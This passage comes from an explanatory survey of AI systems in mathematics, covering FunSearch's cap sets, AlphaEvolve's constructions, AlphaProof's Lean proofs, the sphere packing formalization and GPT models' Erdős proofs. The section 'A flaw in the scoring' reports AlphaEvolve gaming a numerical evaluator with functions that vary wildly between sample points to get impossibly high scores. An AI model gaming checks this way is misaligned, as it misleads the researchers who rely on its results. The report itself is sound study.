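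Conceptually, the tables are continuous with human mathematics, almost trivially, because they contain only addition and multiplication. De Groote's 1978 theory applied without changes to AlphaEvolve's output. AlphaTensor's network may be different. Fawzi and colleagues found that training one network on many sizes improved its performance, and concluded that it was transferring strategies between sizes. Those strategies might be concepts that would interest a mathematician, or they might be many small statistical preferences. It is unclear from the tables which they are, because the tables record the moves but not what made the network select them.

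Humans chose all the questions. They had wondered for half a century whether the product of two 4×4 matrices could be computed with fewer than 49 multiplications. They also decided what counted as a good scheme. When Fawzi and colleagues rewarded short running times on a particular chip instead of a low number of multiplications, AlphaTensor produced schemes for that chip. The 14,000 schemes with 49 multiplications raise the further question of why 2×2 matrices have one best scheme while 4×4 matrices have so many that match Strassen's count. AlphaTensor could not pose that question, because a move in its game is three lists of numbers.

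## FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and constructions written as programs (2023 to 2025)

AlphaTensor's output was a table of coefficients, which gives a solution without the rule that generates it. Two later systems from Google DeepMind, FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), produce computer programs that build a solution or search for one. People can read these programs, and in a few cases mathematicians learned enough from the output to improve on it themselves.

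### Cap sets

FunSearch's best-known results are about cap sets, which are collections of points that contain no line. The points come from a grid in which every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. Three different points form a line if, in each coordinate, their values are either all the same or all different.

In two dimensions, the grid has nine points and twelve lines: three rows, three columns and six diagonals. Most of the diagonals wrap around from one edge of the grid to the opposite edge, as does the line through (0,1), (1,2) and (2,0). The points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set, because three points on a line must take three different values in at least one coordinate, and these four points use only 0 and 1.

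Five points are too many. No row can contain three of them, so the rows contain two, two and one. Call the point that is alone in its row P. Four lines pass through P, and they cover each of the other eight points in the grid once. One of these lines is P's own row, which contains no other chosen point, so the other four chosen points lie on the remaining three lines. Two of them must therefore be on the same line, which puts three chosen points on that line, including P.

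Using only 0s and 1s gives a cap set of 2ⁿ points in n dimensions, but from three dimensions on it is possible to do better. Romera Paredes (2024) listed the best sizes:

| Dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points in the grid | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 | 243 | 729 | 2,187 | 6,561 |
| Best before FunSearch | 2 | 4 | 9 | 20 | 45 | 112 | 236 | 496 |
| FunSearch | 2 | 4 | 9 | 20 | 45 | 112 | 236 | 512 |

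Mathematicians know that the sizes up to dimension six are the largest possible. Beyond that, they only know that sets of these sizes exist.

Writing each point of one cap set in front of each point of another gives a larger cap set, whose size is the product of the two sizes. Two 20-point sets therefore give 400 points in eight dimensions. The earlier record of 496 came from a more complicated combination. For large n, the size of the largest cap set grows roughly like Cⁿ, for some unknown constant C. Repeating the 20-point set shows that C is at least 2.11, and by 2022 more refined combinations had raised this lower bound to 2.2180. Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt proved in 2017 that C is at most 2.756.

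### FunSearch's loop

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, reported the 512-point set in *Nature* that December. FunSearch does not ask a language model for a cap set. Instead, people write a fixed piece of code that goes through all 6,561 points in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a line. The output is therefore always a cap set. FunSearch searches only for the function that assigns the priorities, in a loop of three steps:

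1. It picks two functions from its store, favouring high scores and short code. It puts them in a prompt as versions 0 and 1, followed by the first line of an unwritten version 2.
2. A language model trained on computer code writes version 2.
3. An evaluator runs the new function and counts the points in the resulting cap set. Functions that crash or take too long are thrown away, and the rest go into the store with their scores.

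The first function in the store gives every point priority 0. The fixed code breaks ties in numerical order, so it chooses exactly the points made of 0s and 1s, which is 256 points in eight dimensions. About a million rounds of the loop can double that to 512, but only 4 of 140 runs did so.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis thought the excitement about FunSearch was unwarranted. In *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (2024), he pointed out that the language model is not told which problem it is working on or what the rest of the program does. The starting function does, however, have a one-line description that mentions a cap set. Davis concluded that the model showed remarkably shallow mathematical understanding. Romera-Paredes and colleagues largely agree, since they describe the model as a source of varied programs with "occasionally interesting ideas". Any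 insight is therefore more likely to be in the finished program than in the model's reasoning.

### What people read in the programs

The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* explains how the researchers made sense of the 512 points. They looked at the points in the order in which the code had added them. The first 128 contained no zeros, the next 256 had exactly four nonzero entries, and the last 128 had five. There are 256 points without zeros in eight dimensions, so the set contained half of them. To find out which half, the researchers went back to the priority function and saw that it compared entries in mirrored positions. This short program, a simplified form of the rule they found, generates the first 128 points:

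```
from itertools import product

def matches(v):
    return (v[1] == v[7]) + (v[2] == v[6]) + (v[3] == v[5])

first_part = [v for v in product([1, 2], repeat=8)
              if matches(v) >= 2]
```

The eight entries are numbered 0 to 7. The point (1,1,2,1,2,1,2,2) is in the set because entries 2 and 6 match, and so do entries 3 and 5. Each of the three pairs matches for half of the points, so at least two pairs match for exactly half of the points.

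All 256 points without zeros would form a cap set by themselves, for the same reason that the points made of 0s and 1s do. The 512-point set includes only half of them, which makes room for 384 others. The same idea appears in the Hill cap, the already known 112-point set in six dimensions, which combines half of the 64 points without zeros with 80 others. FunSearch's set is therefore continuous with human mathematics. It is harder to understand fully, because the rules for the other 384 points include a list of 24 permitted arrangements of nonzero entries, with no explanation of why it is those 24.

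The 512 points do not improve the bound on C, since 512 is only about 2.18⁸. For that, the researchers used FunSearch to look for admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into very large ones. An admissible set is also a collection of lists of 0s, 1s and 2s, subject to a different rule. FunSearch found one with lists of length 12 that raised the bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. Shortened to two of its four rules, its priority function looks like this:

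```
for i in range(12):
    if x[i] == 1:
        score -= 0.9 ** (i % 4)
    if x[i] == 1 and x[i - 4] == 1:
        score -= 0.98 ** (30 - i % 4)
```

Here i % 4 is the remainder when i is divided by 4, which is the same for entries 0, 4 and 8. The second rule compares each entry with the one four places earlier, and for the first four entries Python counts back from the end of the list. The function therefore treats the entries as four groups of three, one of which is entries 0, 4 and 8. Rotating the three entries within a group does not change the score. The researchers checked the admissible set itself and found the same symmetry.

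The researchers then searched only for sets with this symmetry. There are far fewer of these, so FunSearch could handle lists of length 24, and the bound rose to 2.2202. Ellenberg, who worked on the project, said in a later talk that Eric Naslund had since improved the bound.

Davis considered this exchange between program and mathematician the most interesting part of the project and gave Ellenberg "99.99% of the credit" for it, which seems too high. Fewer than 1% of the complete admissible sets of length 12 have the symmetry, yet all three runs that found a complete set found a symmetric one. People noticed the pattern and knew how to use it, but FunSearch produced a rare object in a form that made the pattern visible.

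In his talk *Machine Learning and Pure Mathematics*, Ellenberg was surprised that FunSearch could do so well with priorities fixed in advance, which cannot respond to the points already chosen. His own "well-chosen" starting functions did not improve its performance. FunSearch seemed to pick up that the order of the coordinates doesn't matter, but not the much larger family of symmetries that cap sets have. Nor did it seem to discover that two cap sets can be combined into a larger one, which is among the first things a person learns about them. Ellenberg thought FunSearch could offer, among other things, a program that gives a human reader a good idea for the general case.

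### Why short programs favour structure

FunSearch's largest admissible set contains 237,984 lists of 24 digits, but the program that generates it takes up less than a page. Most collections of that size have no short description, because there are far more collections than short programs. A search through short programs therefore skips nearly all patternless collections and concentrates on those with some regularity. It favors symmetric objects because a program can describe one part and repeat it.

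FunSearch strengthens this preference by choosing shorter programs for its prompts. Romera-Paredes and colleagues suggest that the language model adds a second preference, for code like the human-written code it learned from. When they replaced the model with random edits to programs, the search always fell at least 240 lists short of a complete admissible set of 3,003. With the model, two of five runs found all 3,003. The comparison shows that the model makes the search more effective, but not how much of the structure comes from the model's training.

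A short program can still be obscure. The program for the 237,984 lists contains constants such as 0.95 and 0.02 whose purpose is hard to guess. To make the length-12 program easier to interpret, the researchers ran FunSearch again with a small penalty for every high-priority list that the fixed code had to reject. The resulting function was longer but showed the groups of three more clearly.

The preference for structure also fails when the best object has no short description or when the program being scored is itself a search method, and both happen often with AlphaEvolve.

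### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve keeps FunSearch's loop of writing, scoring and selecting programs, but it can rewrite a whole file of several hundred lines, where FunSearch changed one function of 10 to 20 lines. It uses stronger language models and gives them more information about the problem. It often needs only thousands of model outputs, where FunSearch used millions, and it can spend hours scoring one program.

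In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. In most of them, the goal is to find an object that makes some number as large or as small as possible. The set includes both solved and open problems.

The team ran AlphaEvolve in two modes. In search mode, each program is a search method that gets a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, to improve the best object found so far. One call to a language model can lead to millions of attempts that each take little compute. The programs are hard to interpret and do not need to describe the object they find. In generalizer mode, a program has to build a good object for any size n, and its score is an average over many sizes. This works more like FunSearch, because a program that only stores a list of answers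 will fail on new sizes. The team got more general programs when they gave AlphaEvolve earlier solutions only for small n.

AlphaEvolve's search and generalizer modes gave different results on a problem about overlapping triangles. The task is to place n thin triangles, each leaning at a different angle, so that together they cover as little area as possible. Uri Keich's arrangement sets each triangle's position from the binary digits of a number. In search mode, AlphaEvolve beat it within an hour or two for particular values of n, with irregular arrangements that lacked Keich's repeating pattern. In generalizer mode, it did worse than Keich's arrangement for large n until the team suggested his construction as a starting point.

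### Matches, records and misses

AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known construction for most of the 67 problems. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) singles out one success, an optimal arrangement of tiles for a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Some of the matches probably relied heavily on memory. In one classical inequality, the best function is the bell curve, and AlphaEvolve proposed it immediately or after one or two attempts. Familiarity with human mathematics made this answer easier to understand, since ordinary numerical optimization would have produced a list of values close to a bell curve, which a person would have had to recognize.

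These are some of the results where it beat or missed the known value:

| Number to improve | Known value | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Spheres that can touch one equal sphere in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 592 | 593 |
| Difference bases: size squared divided by n, for a set whose differences include 1 to n (lower is better) | 2.6571 | 2.6390 |
| Lowest peak when a function slides past its mirror image (lower is better) | 1.50992 | 1.5032 |
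| Constant in the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality (higher is better) | 1.5675 | 1.5080, or about 1.533 with hints |
| Lower bound on the density of primes by an elementary method (higher is better) | 0.9926 | 0.938 |

AlphaEvolve also failed to find counterexamples to several conjectures, but that is not necessarily a miss, since the conjectures may be true.

For the prime density problem, the team told AlphaEvolve only that the score had something to do with number theory. AlphaEvolve still arrived at the Möbius function, which is 0 for numbers divisible by a square and otherwise 1 or −1 depending on whether the number of prime factors is even or odd. Ellenberg had described a neural network trained on examples of the same function. It did much better than chance by giving 0 for multiples of 4 and guessing otherwise. He remarked that a network could detect enough square factors to be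 almost 100% accurate about which numbers have one, and still have learned 0% of the concept. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a system has found an idea people could use.

### A flaw in the scoring

The first problem the team tried was to find a function that stays as similar as possible to shifted copies of itself, as measured by an integral. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. A numerical estimate uses the function's values at a limited number of points, so it can be badly wrong for a function that varies wildly between them. AlphaEvolve repeatedly ended up with such functions, and their scores were impossibly high.

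Georgiev and colleagues call this a "cheating phenomenon" and report other cases, including conditions that the evaluator checked only at sample points. For the function problem, they would now allow only step functions with fixed step widths, which leave no room for hidden variation. FunSearch's cap sets don't have this weakness, because a computer can check every triple of points exactly. For problems with numerical scores, people must understand the evaluator well enough to tell whether a record is real.

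### From a construction to a proof

When a program works for many sizes, that is evidence but not proof that it works for all of them. The team did find a proof for finite field Kakeya sets. In a three-dimensional grid with p values per coordinate, where p is a prime and arithmetic wraps around at p, a Kakeya set is a set of points that contains a complete line in every direction. The aim is to make the set as small as possible.

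In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve found a construction that worked for all the tested primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. It builds the set out of the remainders that square numbers leave when divided by p, which are a standard tool in number theory. The team gave the program to Deep Think, a reasoning system from Google. Deep Think derived an exact formula for the size,

¼p³ + ⅞p² − ⅛,

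and a proof of it. For p = 5, this gives 53 of the grid's 125 points. The team compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes, and then used AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for formal proofs, to turn the argument into a Lean proof.

The improvement was small. Earlier work already had the p³ and p² terms, and only the smaller terms were new. The proof is long but mostly elementary counting, so a number theorist could follow it.

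In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof connected the construction to elliptic curves, a central topic in number theory, which explained why the error term grows like p^1.5. The proof was too hard for AlphaProof, and there was no exact formula to compare with computed sizes, so people checked the proof by hand. They also found that the construction was close to one in a published paper that they had not given to AlphaEvolve.

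### Better numbers and new ideas

The record for the sliding function improved without a new mathematical idea. Mathematicians once conjectured that a simple formula gave the lowest possible peak, π/2 (about 1.571). Numerical searches had already beaten it, and AlphaEvolve lowered the peak further with a very irregular function. In a related problem, it raised a bound to 0.961 using a function with 50,000 steps. Nobody has drawn a general principle from these examples, and if the best functions really are irregular, there may be no simple rule to find. Beating the earlier record for the sliding function cost as little as a few dollars in language-model fees.

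The result on difference bases was a larger numerical improvement, but people supplied the main idea. AlphaEvolve could not beat the old record until the team gave it code for a known construction, Singer difference sets. The team reports that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert in the problem used it.

People learned more from AlphaEvolve's work on Nikodym sets, which are related to Kakeya sets. A set is Nikodym if every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. AlphaEvolve proposed a three-dimensional construction from complicated surfaces that Deep Think struggled to analyse. The team replaced these with simpler surfaces and added a probabilistic argument, which gave a better construction than both AlphaEvolve's and the previous best. Tao developed it into a separate paper. This is digestion in his sense, although people kept their own simplification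 instead of AlphaEvolve's construction.

In another experiment, the team was studying an inequality about polynomials whose roots add up to zero, and thought they knew the best constants. AlphaEvolve's examples suggested that some of the constants could be improved. The team looked at the polynomials and found a short explanation for their mistake. One of their bounds was exact only if all the roots had the same size, but an odd number of nonzero real roots of the same size, such as 1, 1 and −1, cannot add up to zero. The team conjectured improved inequalities, which the mathematician Quanyu Tang later proved with a new method.

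Georgiev and colleagues concluded that AlphaEvolve is best at finding constructions that were within reach of existing mathematics but would have taken people too long to find. They thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea. People chose nearly all the questions, although the difference-base problem came from an AI system the team used to search the mathematical literature.

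## AlphaProof and machine-written Lean proofs (2024 to early 2026)

AlphaTensor, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve mostly produced objects and left any proofs to people or other programs. AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in July 2024, writes proofs in Lean, so nobody has to read them to know they are correct. People who read parts of the first few found sensible mathematics in very strange code. By early 2026 another company's program was writing Lean proofs hundreds of thousands of lines long.

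### Proving as a game

AlphaProof treats a proof as a game for one player. The position is the set of available facts and remaining goals that Lean shows partway through a proof. A move is a tactic. In the Lean proof about even numbers, for example, the first tactic left the goal unchanged and added one fact, m = a + a. Lean rejects any tactic that doesn't apply, and the player wins when no goals remain.

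According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaProof combines a pre-trained language model with AlphaZero, the game-playing program that AlphaTensor also adapted. It searches through possible proof steps and the positions they lead to. A tactic can replace a goal with several new ones, all of which need proofs. Rigby's *AlphaProof Paper*, summarising a blog post by Julian Schrittwieser, one of the researchers, explains that the search then judges the position by the hardest of the new goals. In the version Boulay, Moulin and Chai describe in *Alphaproof and the IMO*, each move has a reward of −1. This favours proofs with few tactics, but a line full of nested commands gets the same penalty as a plain one, and there is no reward for readability.

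### Eighty million practice problems

A theorem prover needs statements worth proving to practise on, whereas a chess program can practise by playing against itself. People had written few such statements in Lean, so DeepMind trained a version of its Gemini language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. The problems ranged from middle-school exercises to Olympiad questions, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*. By the time Thomas Hubert, Rishi Mehta and colleagues published the method in *Nature* in November 2025, the collection had grown to 80 million formal statements (Nature Asia, 2025), or about 80 for each original problem.

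AlphaProof tries both to prove and to disprove each statement, so a problem mistranslated into a false statement can still be useful practice, because AlphaProof may be able to disprove it. Whenever Lean accepts a proof, AlphaProof trains on it, which helps it prove harder statements. In this loop, AlphaProof learns from proofs it produced itself, although people supplied the questions.

When a problem is still too hard after this general training, AlphaProof generates variants of it and repeats the loop on only the problem and its variants until it finds a full proof. A person who is stuck might also try an easier version first, but AlphaProof ends up with a network specialised in a single problem.

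### The 2024 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly competition for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem (problems 1, 2 and 6). Only five contestants solved problem 6. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate DeepMind program that does not use Lean, solved problem 4, in geometry. Neither program solved the two combinatorics problems. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, both former gold medallists, graded the solutions and gave them 28 points out of 42. That score was at the top of the silver range, one point short of gold, which 58 of the 609 contestants won.

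The students had two sessions of four and a half hours. AlphaGeometry 2 needed 19 seconds once it had the problem in formal language, but AlphaProof took up to three days. People translated the problems by hand, without giving away the answers. Where a problem asked for a number or a set, AlphaProof received a Lean statement with a gap where the answer belonged, as Eric Wieser (2024) confirmed in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, on the Lean community's discussion forum. Gemini filled the gap with hundreds of candidate answers, according to a passage from the *Nature* paper that a reader quotes in Wieser's 2025 thread *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*. AlphaProof then had to settle on the right answer and prove it.

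### Ordinary ideas in strange code

Problem 6 is about functions f that turn fractions into fractions. As Chen (2024), in *IMO 2024 Solution Notes*, gives it, f is "aquaesulian" if, for every x and y,

f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y or f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y).

The task is to find the largest number of different values that f(r) + f(−r) can take for any one such function. The answer is two. The Lean community's library has a human-written proof in two parts with helpful names. `card_le_two` shows that there are never more than two values, and `fExample` is a function that reaches two. It rounds x down to a whole number, then subtracts the amount rounded off. It sends ½ to 0 − ½ = −½ and −½ to −1 − ½ = −1½, which add up to −2. For whole numbers, the sum is 0.

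AlphaProof's version is harder on the reader, starting with the statement. Its input had to be one self-contained theorem, so people turned the definition of "aquaesulian" into one of the theorem's assumptions, a device that *IMO Lean formalization conventions* calls artificial. The proof itself contains odder things. To apply a function u to the fraction −a, a person would write `u (-a)`. The mathematician Floris van Doorn found this instead:

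```
u<|@@↑(( (-a )))
```

It means the same thing. The arrow normally marks a conversion from one kind of number to another, but there is nothing to convert here, and the @ signs have no effect.

In problem 2, the mathematics is strange too. The proof opens with an induction on the number 12, which AlphaProof writes as (10)+2. An induction proves a claim for 0 and then shows that if it is true for one number, it is true for the next. The claim in problem 2 does not involve the number 12, so the case of 0 is the whole problem, and the step to the next number only requires proving the claim from itself. AlphaProof solves the problem inside the case of 0 and then proves the step with a needlessly elaborate command.

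DeepMind's supplement to the *Nature* paper includes a proof whose idea can be separated completely from its code. It solves a problem from the Putnam competition for American and Canadian undergraduates about a function f that sends each point in the plane to a point in the plane. Let p be the rate at which the first output coordinate changes with the first input coordinate, and s the rate at which the second output changes with the second input. Let q and r be the two cross rates. All four are positive everywhere, and so is ps − ¼(q + r)². The task is to prove that f never sends two different points to the same point.

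Suppose it does, and call the points a and B. Walk in a straight line from B to a, and keep track of how far the output of f has moved in the direction of the walk. If the walk goes v₁ across and v₂ up, this distance changes at a rate proportional to

pv₁² + (q + r)v₁v₂ + sv₂².

Multiplying by 4s gives

(2sv₂ + (q + r)v₁)² + (4ps − (q + r)²)v₁²,

which is positive under the assumptions of the problem. The distance therefore increases all the way, so f cannot end up where it started. This contradicts the supposition that it sends a and B to the same place.

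A strong undergraduate might well write this argument, and it is the one in AlphaProof's proof. The Lean code sets up the walk in one line:

```
let R M:= f$ AffineMap.lineMap B a (M: ℝ)
```

Here R M is the output of f when the walk has covered a fraction M of the way from B to a. The distance appears a little later, with the two coordinates numbered 0 and 1:

```
R M 0*(a 0-B 0)+ R M (1) * ( a (1)-B (1))
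```

A reader who already knows the idea can recognize it in this proof, but finding it without help is much harder. The two points are called a and B, while b is the name of the assumption that f(a) = f(B). R later becomes the name of an inequality. The 1s are in brackets but the 0s are not. The last step gives Lean the square from the formula above as a hint, without indicating where it came from.

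Lean proofs do not have to look like this. Diehl, in *The Future of Maths May Be Deeply Weird*, reproduces a human-written proof that there are infinitely many primes, which begins:

```
let p := minFac (n ! + 1)
```

Here p is the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. Anyone who has seen Euclid's proof will recognize its main idea, and the next few lines give short names to the facts that finish the argument.

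### What mathematicians made of the proofs

On the forum, van Doorn called the proofs "so incredibly ugly, it's amazing". He had read only the first few lines of each, and was impressed that a program could take such pointless steps and still reach a solution. He thought an Olympiad jury would probably give full marks to a proof containing an induction on 12, because juries forgive irrelevant material if the right argument is also there. The pointless steps reminded others of game-playing programs that make aimless moves once they are winning. Myers suggested that the steps might give the network extra room to compute before a hard step, in which case they would be worth studying. Nobody in the discussion had evidence for either explanation.

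Gowers found it "very impressive" that a program could come up with one of the non-obvious constructions in the solutions. Lemmata's *AlphaProof and the IMO* concluded that AlphaProof could not yet produce anything people would consider creative. The Putnam proof fits a view between these two, because its idea is good but of a familiar kind.

Kim Morrison, who works on Lean and mathlib, thought the odd syntax showed that AlphaProof had learned mainly by playing against Lean and much less from human proofs. She was excited, but she called the question of whether future AI and human mathematicians would understand one another "a little worrying". The first releases were easier to follow than the program's raw output because Lean experts had added comments to explain the steps. The *Nature* paper left out the comments so that each proof would fit on a page.

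Morrison also described how a mathematician could use a proof she never understood. Someone working on a large problem often thinks of a smaller claim that might help but could be false. If a machine simply answered "yes", she would know that the approach was worth pursuing. This is Rav's oracle on a small scale, where it seems harmless because the person still has to build the larger argument. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist, doubted that one could infer much about research from Olympiad success. He argued that Olympiad problems need only a short list of techniques, whereas theorems in his field help explain how things fit together.

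Jason Rute, who follows research on machine provers, expected that language models could make such proofs readable with existing technology, since improving the style of a correct proof is easier than finding one. Jason Gross objected with a hypothetical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the statement that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If the proof checked every case with numbers up to 10¹⁰⁰ one at a time, turning it into something as short as the real proof would be about as hard as proving the theorem from scratch. Rute replied that he had only meant style. AlphaProof's Putnam proof needs only that kind of improvement. It already contains the idea, so better names, some comments and a more natural order would make it legible.

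### Sphere packing in 200,000 lines

Other provers soon overtook AlphaProof. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 Putnam problems of 2025 in Lean, and that AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12. Some of these systems also began to formalize research. Numina-Lean-Agent, for example, worked with two human experts on formalizing the Brascamp–Lieb inequality. In this kind of work, the machine starts from a proof that people have already found and understood, and fills in every detail.

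The largest early example was sphere packing, the problem of how densely equal balls can fill space without overlapping. Until 2016 mathematicians had solved it only in dimensions one to three. In 2003 Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies had shown that a function with certain properties would set an upper limit on the density. Maryna Viazovska found a function for eight dimensions whose limit equals the density of the best packing known. She built it from modular forms, which are functions with exceptional symmetry. She and others then solved dimension 24 in a similar way, and her work earned her a Fields Medal in 2022.

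In March 2024 Sidharth Hariharan and Viazovska started a project to write the eight-dimensional proof in Lean. The team divided the argument into a detailed plan and worked through it for almost two years. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gauss, an autoformalization program from the company Math, Inc., completed the final stages in February 2026. According to EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI*, those stages took five days and dimension 24 took another two weeks. Auguste Poiroux, who worked on the formalization, told Scientific American that Gauss had only the published paper to work from for dimension 24.

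Accounts of the code's size differ. Scientific American gives about 120,000 lines for dimension 24, and EPFL gives more than 200,000. Math, Inc.'s *Completing the Formal Proof of Higher-Dimensional Sphere Packing* (2026) says that the code peaked at 500,000 lines and that Gauss then reworked it into a released version of about 200,000. The released version covers one group of results and is about a tenth the size of mathlib.

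Live Science's *AI just verified a proof* celebrated a level of certainty that human referees could not have reached on their own. The people whose project it had been were less happy. Hariharan told Scientific American that they had spent two years on it and had set aside part of the formalization for a student's undergraduate thesis. Poiroux admitted that "in the excitement" his side had not fully considered the consequences.

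### Bessis's complaint and the reply

The mathematician David Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, argued that something was wrong with the code as well. He began with his own career. One of his favourite theorems took only a few pages to prove once he had the right definitions, but finding them was hard. Other people later adopted the definitions, which were included in a 700-page book. But he made his reputation with a different result, the solution of a well-known conjecture, in which he used one of the same definitions as "a magic ingredient".

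Bessis thinks that rewarding theorems in this way worked because a hard theorem usually required a new concept. Anyone who solved a famous problem had probably also produced a concept that other people could use. If a program can prove theorems without producing such concepts, the reward no longer reliably goes to the work mathematicians want.

Bessis saw the sphere packing code as an example of this. Mathlib is useful because it consists of general definitions and theorems that fit together. Bessis complained that Gauss's code offers nothing comparable, and that a mathematician with a different problem about modular forms would not know which parts to take from it. He expected formal mathematics to split into two layers, mathlib and a growing mass of correct but unintelligible proofs that he called "Mathslop". He also doubted that anyone would tidy up the sphere packing code, because Math,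 Inc. had already received the credit for being first.

Some readers replied that passing Lean's check is enough to show that a proof is correct. Programmers trust compilers without reading the machine code they produce, and Lean's kernel gives a stronger guarantee because it checks each proof individually. This reply is right about truth. Once people have checked the theorem's statement, the definitions behind it and any extra assumptions, they don't need to read the rest of the 200,000 lines. They can also use the theorem in later work, as they have used the four colour theorem for decades.

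Bessis had not questioned whether the theorem was true, though. A mathematician cannot learn from a passed check whether the code contains a general theorem that she could use elsewhere, or why eight dimensions are special. A passed check also does not guarantee that the code will keep working. When the mathematician Timothy Chow pasted AlphaProof's Putnam proof into Lean in November 2025, it failed because people had since changed one of the tactics it used, and somebody had to suggest a repair. Maintaining 200,000 lines in this way is a serious job for anyone who does not know what each part is for.

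Bessis may have been too pessimistic about the tidying up. Math, Inc. has promised to keep the code usable and maintainable, and is working with Hariharan and other experts. Hariharan and colleagues also list remaining objectives for their project, even though Lean has accepted the theorem. Cutting 500,000 lines to 200,000 suggests that Rute was right about how much a program can clean up by itself. But shorter code can still lack the general definitions that Bessis wanted.

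The comparison with compilers would also fail if a machine found a new proof directly in Lean, because mathematicians would have only the code. Programmers can ignore machine code because they have the source code, which people wrote and can read. For sphere packing, Viazovska's papers are the source, so nobody lost any understanding when Gauss turned them into Lean.

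## Research problems solved in ordinary mathematical prose (October 2025 to August 2026)

AlphaProof's proofs are certain to be correct but hard to read. General-purpose language models such as OpenAI's GPT series write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, which a specialist can read like any other paper, but their arguments are not guaranteed to be correct or new.

### Ten problems that already had solutions

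The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than 1,000 problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. As The Decoder reported, Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misinterpretation". On his site, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed, and Weil deleted the post.

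The ten solutions were entirely human mathematics. Finding them was still useful, because work on one problem is often scattered across papers that use different terms. Tao thought such literature searches were the most immediate use of AI in mathematics. But the episode also showed that a readable, correct answer from a language model may be someone else's work.

### First Proof

First Proof, a test that a group of mathematicians ran in February 2026, was designed so that models could not look up the solutions. Specialists in several fields contributed ten questions that they had answered in unpublished work, and anyone could submit AI-generated answers. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that nearly all the submissions were in prose and only one had a Lean verification. People checked some of the others by hand, but in May it was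 still unclear whether the rest were correct, so the test had no definitive score.

Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, said AI-written proofs take so long to judge because they can look convincing and their mistakes are slow to find. Lean rejects AlphaProof's failed attempts, but a failed proof in prose can look just like a successful one. Many people ask a chatbot to check such proofs, which catches some errors, misses many and reports others that don't exist. Lean could show whether a proof is correct, but people have translated only a limited range of mathematics into it. For a second round in June, the organizers planned to check every solution by hand.

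Castelvecchi reported in May 2026 that AI models could produce proofs of at most three or four pages, short enough for a specialist to check in a reasonable time. The two best-known results of that spring both have short proofs.

### Erdős problem 1196

A set of whole numbers greater than 1 is primitive if none of its members divides another. The primes are one example, and the numbers from 51 to 100 are another. Erdős gave each primitive set a score by adding up 1/(n log n) for its members n, where log is the natural logarithm. For example, 2 contributes about 0.72 and 101 about 0.002. Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, proved in 2022 that the primes have the highest possible score, about 1.64.

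Problem 1196, which Erdős posed with András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi in 1966, is about primitive sets that contain only large numbers. The question is whether the highest possible score approaches 1 as the smallest permitted number grows. The limit cannot be below 1, because the numbers with exactly k prime factors form a primitive set whose score approaches 1 as k grows. Lichtman had proved that the limit is at most about 1.399.

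In April 2026, Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*, the model took about 80 minutes to find a proof and another 30 to write it up.

The proof depends on chains of divisors. In a chain such as 3, 6, 12, each number divides the next, so a primitive set can contain at most one of them. One can picture water flowing down from very large numbers, always from a number to one of its divisors. Each drop follows a chain, so it passes through at most one member of a primitive set, and the amounts passing through all the members add up to no more than the total flow. If the total is about 1, and about 1/(n log n) of it passes through each large number n, then a primitive set of large numbers cannot score much more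 than 1.

The hard part is deciding how each number should split its water among its divisors. In *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026) explain that earlier work had, in effect, sent all of the water from n to n divided by its largest prime factor. From 12 the water goes to 4, then to 2, then to 1. But the amount passing through a number then depends on its largest prime factor, and the argument gives a limit of only about 1.78. Lichtman reached 1.399 by also considering the second-largest prime factor. In the discussion under Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196*, he described a plan to continue with the third, the fourth and so on, but each further factor added a dimension to an already complicated optimization problem.

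GPT-5.4 Pro's proof uses the von Mangoldt function Λ, a standard tool in number theory. Λ(q) equals log p if q is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. For any n, the values of Λ at all the divisors of n add up to log n. A number n can therefore send the fraction Λ(q)/log n of its water to n/q, and the fractions add up to 1. For n = 12 they are:

| Divide by | Water goes to | Fraction |
|---|---|---|
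| 2 | 6 | log 2 / log 12 ≈ 0.28 |
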